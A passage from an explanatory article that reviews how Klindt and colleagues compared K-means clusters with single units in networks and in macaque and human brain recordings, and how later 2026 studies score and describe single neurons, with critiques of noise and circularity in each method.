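The two scores did not correlate across the 27 combinations. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) scored only 0.16 on autointerpretability, and the one with the highest autointerpretability score (0.43) scored 0.001 on monosemanticity. Neither score correlated strongly with more technical measures such as sparsity or reconstruction quality.

It is unclear which of the two scores is closer to human understanding. In a survey with 16 users, the autointerpretability score correlated with human performance at 0.62, but this covers only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The captions also lose visual detail, so a feature that people would recognise at once could score badly because the captioning model failed to describe it. The monosemanticity score compares whole images, while these autoencoders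 learned from small patches, which probably explains some of the disagreement between the scores.

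## The same comparison in brain recordings

Neuroscientists had found brain cells with mixed selectivity well before anyone proposed the superposition hypothesis, so Klindt and colleagues asked whether the cortex also stores features along directions that mix several neurons. Their method needs only one number per image for each unit, so it can use a neuron's firing rate in place of a network channel's activation. They ran K-means on the responses in three published datasets and compared the resulting clusters with the recorded units on the in-silico two-choice task.

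### Face cells and other objects

The first dataset comes from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. Some patches of IT contain many *face cells*, which respond more to faces than to other objects. *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023) analysed responses in and around these patches. The data cover 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, 447 of faces and 932 of other objects.

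Earlier researchers had studied face cells almost only with pictures of faces. Vinken and colleagues found that a cell's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain this relationship, but information in networks trained on general objects did. Vinken and colleagues concluded that a face cell is best understood as a direction in a general space of objects, and criticised looking only at the images that excite a cell most.

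In the same data, Klindt and colleagues found clusters whose top images show faces, keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. The clusters' advantage over single sites on the two-choice task was at least as large as in the ResNet50. Most pairs of sites were again less clear than the better site alone, but some were clearer. Klindt and colleagues agree that top images give an incomplete picture of a single neuron, but they argue that the top images of a cluster are meaningful and that clusters stay predictable over a wide range of responses.

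These clusters do not show that the object space consists of separate features. K-means divides any set of points into groups, even if the points are spread out evenly, and images at neighbouring points tend to show similar objects. The clusters also depend on which photographs were in the experiment. A cluster for keyboard keys can appear only if several of the 1,379 images show keyboard keys.

Face cells may not keep to one direction either. Yuelin Shi and colleagues studied this in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026). According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, they saw populations of face cells switch very quickly from an object-general code, used to detect a face, to a face-specific code, used to tell faces apart. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* reports that faces reconstructed from the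 later responses contained more information about identity. Using a single firing rate per image could blend the two codes, and a direction found in such data might then match neither.

### Single neurons and disentangled factors

The second dataset contains 159 neurons from a macaque face area called AM (anterior middle), recorded while two animals looked at 2,100 greyscale images of faces. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used it in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* to ask whether single neurons are disentangled. A representation is *disentangled* if each of its units responds to one underlying factor in the data, such as a face's age or whether it is smiling. In an entangled representation, changing only the age would alter many units, each of which also responds to other factors.

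Higgins and colleagues compared the neurons with β-VAEs, networks that compress an image into a few numbers, called latent units, and reconstruct the image from them. Training also penalises latent units that are not independent of one another, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The researchers predicted each neuron's responses from the latent units. A neuron had a high *alignment* score if the prediction put most of its weight on a single latent unit.

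Across 400 β-VAEs, models that disentangled the faces better also aligned better with the neurons (a correlation of 0.96). For example, one neuron matched a latent unit for gender, and another matched a unit for smiling. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the real neurons with random weighted averages of all 159, alignment fell almost to the level of a random baseline, so the single neurons are not an arbitrary set of axes.

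Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison with K-means clusters in place of neurons, and the clusters tended to score even higher on measures of disentanglement. This is compatible with the original result, because a few mixtures of neurons could be better than a single neuron even if most are worse. A random average blends almost everything the neurons encode, while K-means selects particular mixtures that separate groups of images.

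However, brain recordings are noisy, which gives clusters an advantage that they did not have in the ResNet50. Suppose four neurons all follow the same single factor, and half of the variance in each neuron's responses is independent noise. Each neuron then has a correlation of 0.71 with the factor, but their average has a correlation of 0.89 because averaging cancels some of the noise. This example is realistic here, because Higgins and colleagues found that several neurons often shared similar preferences. Each animal also saw each image only three to five times, so each neuron's average response to an image still contains a good deal of noise.

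Klindt and colleagues also found that units and clusters with higher in-silico accuracy correlated more strongly with some latent unit of the best-disentangled model. They take this as evidence that their measures of interpretability are related to disentanglement, which has a more exact mathematical definition. Noise could again explain part of the relationship, since a noisy neuron is harder to predict and less correlated with any model.

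The meaning of a disentangled unit is not always obvious to people, either. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to label the 11 latent units of a β-VAE, with 17 options for each. On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear unit to 70.5% for the clearest.

### Transfer between people and scan sessions

The third dataset uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues released it in 2022 as a resource for linking neuroscience with artificial intelligence, so it has no original finding about single units to compare with the reanalysis. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes over 30 to 40 scan sessions. According to *Representations in human primary visual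 cortex drift over time* (2023), by Zvi Roth and Elisha Merriam, the scanner recorded volumes 1.8 mm across, called voxels, and all eight people shared a set of 1,000 images.

In the first person's data, Klindt and colleagues found that clusters were more predictable than single voxels in every brain area they examined. The advantage tended to be larger in early visual areas when the program compared images by colour, and in higher areas, including those that respond most strongly to faces or bodies, when it used category labels. This fits what neuroscientists know about the visual system.

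A voxel contains many neurons, so its response already combines theirs. The comparison is therefore between small mixtures set by anatomy and larger ones chosen by K-means. It can show that patterns across voxels are informative, but not whether the neurons inside them have mixed selectivity.

Klindt and colleagues also tested whether clusters respond more consistently than voxels across brains and across sessions. The comparison across brains used the 1,000 shared images and concerns *universality*, the idea that different systems learn the same features. The comparison across sessions used 88 images that appeared in both session 13 and session 14, and concerns *representational drift*, a gradual change in how the same brain responds to the same things. In both tests, the clusters' responses were more strongly correlated than the voxels' responses.

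To move a cluster to another person, Klindt and colleagues average the second person's responses to the images in that cluster. This average becomes the cluster's new centre, so the second person's responses do not have to form the same clusters on their own. Averaging over images also reduces noise, an advantage that single voxels lack.

The procedure can create a correlation between sessions even when the brain data contain no signal. An image that contributed to a centre tends to score high along the centre's direction because its own response is part of the average. If the same images define the centre in both sessions, they will score high in both. With 100 voxels of pure noise, 88 images and four images per cluster, the expected correlation between sessions is about 0.5, compared with zero for a single voxel. Computing the centres from some images and testing them on others would remove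 this effect, but Klindt and colleagues do not mention doing so.

Independent evidence supports the idea that patterns across voxels are more stable than single voxels. Klindt and colleagues note that Roth and Merriam found drift in the primary visual cortex, but that the relative positions of the activity patterns for different images stayed stable across sessions. Clusters depend on these relative positions, so they could plausibly survive drift. Two consecutive sessions are a weak test of this, because little may have changed between them.

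### Colour, labels and LPIPS in high-level areas

LPIPS agreed best with human choices in the early stages of a network, but IT cortex is a late stage of the visual system. No participants judged the neurons, voxels or clusters, so nobody knows whether LPIPS predicts human choices for them.

The other two measures partly address this objection because neither depends on LPIPS. Clusters also did better on the label measure in both the Vinken data and the fMRI data. But the Vinken labels distinguish only three broad groups of images, so a cluster can do well by separating those groups without picking out anything as specific as keyboard keys. The colour measure uses average colour, which is a poor guide to what a face cell detects.

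The objection is strongest for the Higgins data. The images have no category labels, and they are greyscale, so the colour measure reduces to average brightness. Klindt and colleagues fed the grey values into all three colour channels to compute LPIPS, and LPIPS is the only measure behind the link they report between in-silico accuracy and disentanglement.

All three measures are open to the objection that K-means clusters may look coherent by construction. The brain data weaken one version of this objection, because the clusters come from a brain rather than from a network similar to the one behind LPIPS. But since clusters score higher than single units even in an untrained network, finding the same gap in a brain is not enough to establish superposition.

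### Scoring and describing single neurons automatically

Two papers from 2026, each sharing an author with the 2023 paper, put more emphasis on single neurons. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study mathematically when a network should give each underlying factor its own neuron. They prove that this is the best solution for a classification task under idealised conditions, including activations that are never negative, a preference for low activity, and exactly as many neurons as factors. In another setting, where the labels depend only on a compressed mixture of the factors, individual neurons can still mix several factors. Sparse coding can then recover the factors if only a few occur at once and the mixture keeps different combinations distinguishable.

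If two systems have recovered the same factors, a clean unit in one should have a counterpart in the other. Zhou and Klindt tested this by computing the MIS of each unit and its highest absolute correlation with any unit in a second system. In all twelve ordered pairs of four vision networks, units with a higher MIS tended to have a closer counterpart.

The result for brains was much weaker. The study used recordings of responses to 3,200 images from the IT cortex of two macaques, with 58 neurons in one animal and 110 in the other. The correlation between MIS and the closeness of the best match was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.099) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and each would account for only about 2% of the variation between neurons. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because a neuron with less noise should have both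 a higher MIS and a closer match. The study also did not compare single neurons with mixtures, so it does not test the 2023 result directly.

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described single neurons in words, using 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate one. Each neuron had a *digital twin*, a network trained to predict its responses, which let the researchers screen 1.2 million images instead of the few thousand that an animal can view. A language model captioned the 15 images with the highest predicted responses for each neuron and condensed the captions into a description. It described one V4 neuron's preferred image feature as a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye.

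To test a description, Lad and colleagues had an image generator draw new pictures from it, and adjusted the position, size and rotation of each picture to suit the neuron. They then used the digital twin to predict the neuron's response. In both areas, the predicted response to the best generated picture exceeded the 95th percentile of responses to natural images for 96.1% of neurons. Random images with the same adjustments did so for only 8.8% of neurons in V4 and 8.1% in V1. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron produced pictures that brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the tested neurons in V4, but 56.6% in V1.

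Lad and colleagues conclude that interpretable single neurons are more common than researchers have usually thought, though they say their results do not settle the debate about superposition. Their test checks whether a description is sufficient to excite a neuron, not whether it covers everything the neuron responds to, so a description that mentions only cars could pass for a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. They also left out neurons that the digital twin predicted poorly, which removed almost half of those recorded in V4. They have not yet shown the generated pictures to an animal.

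Their work nevertheless suggests another reason why single neurons did badly in the 2023 comparison. Lad and colleagues point out that a neuron can seem uninterpretable when an experiment's image set is too small to include what it prefers. With 1,379 images, a neuron's top five may be only loosely related to its preferred feature, so they could look unrelated to one another even if the neuron detects one thing.
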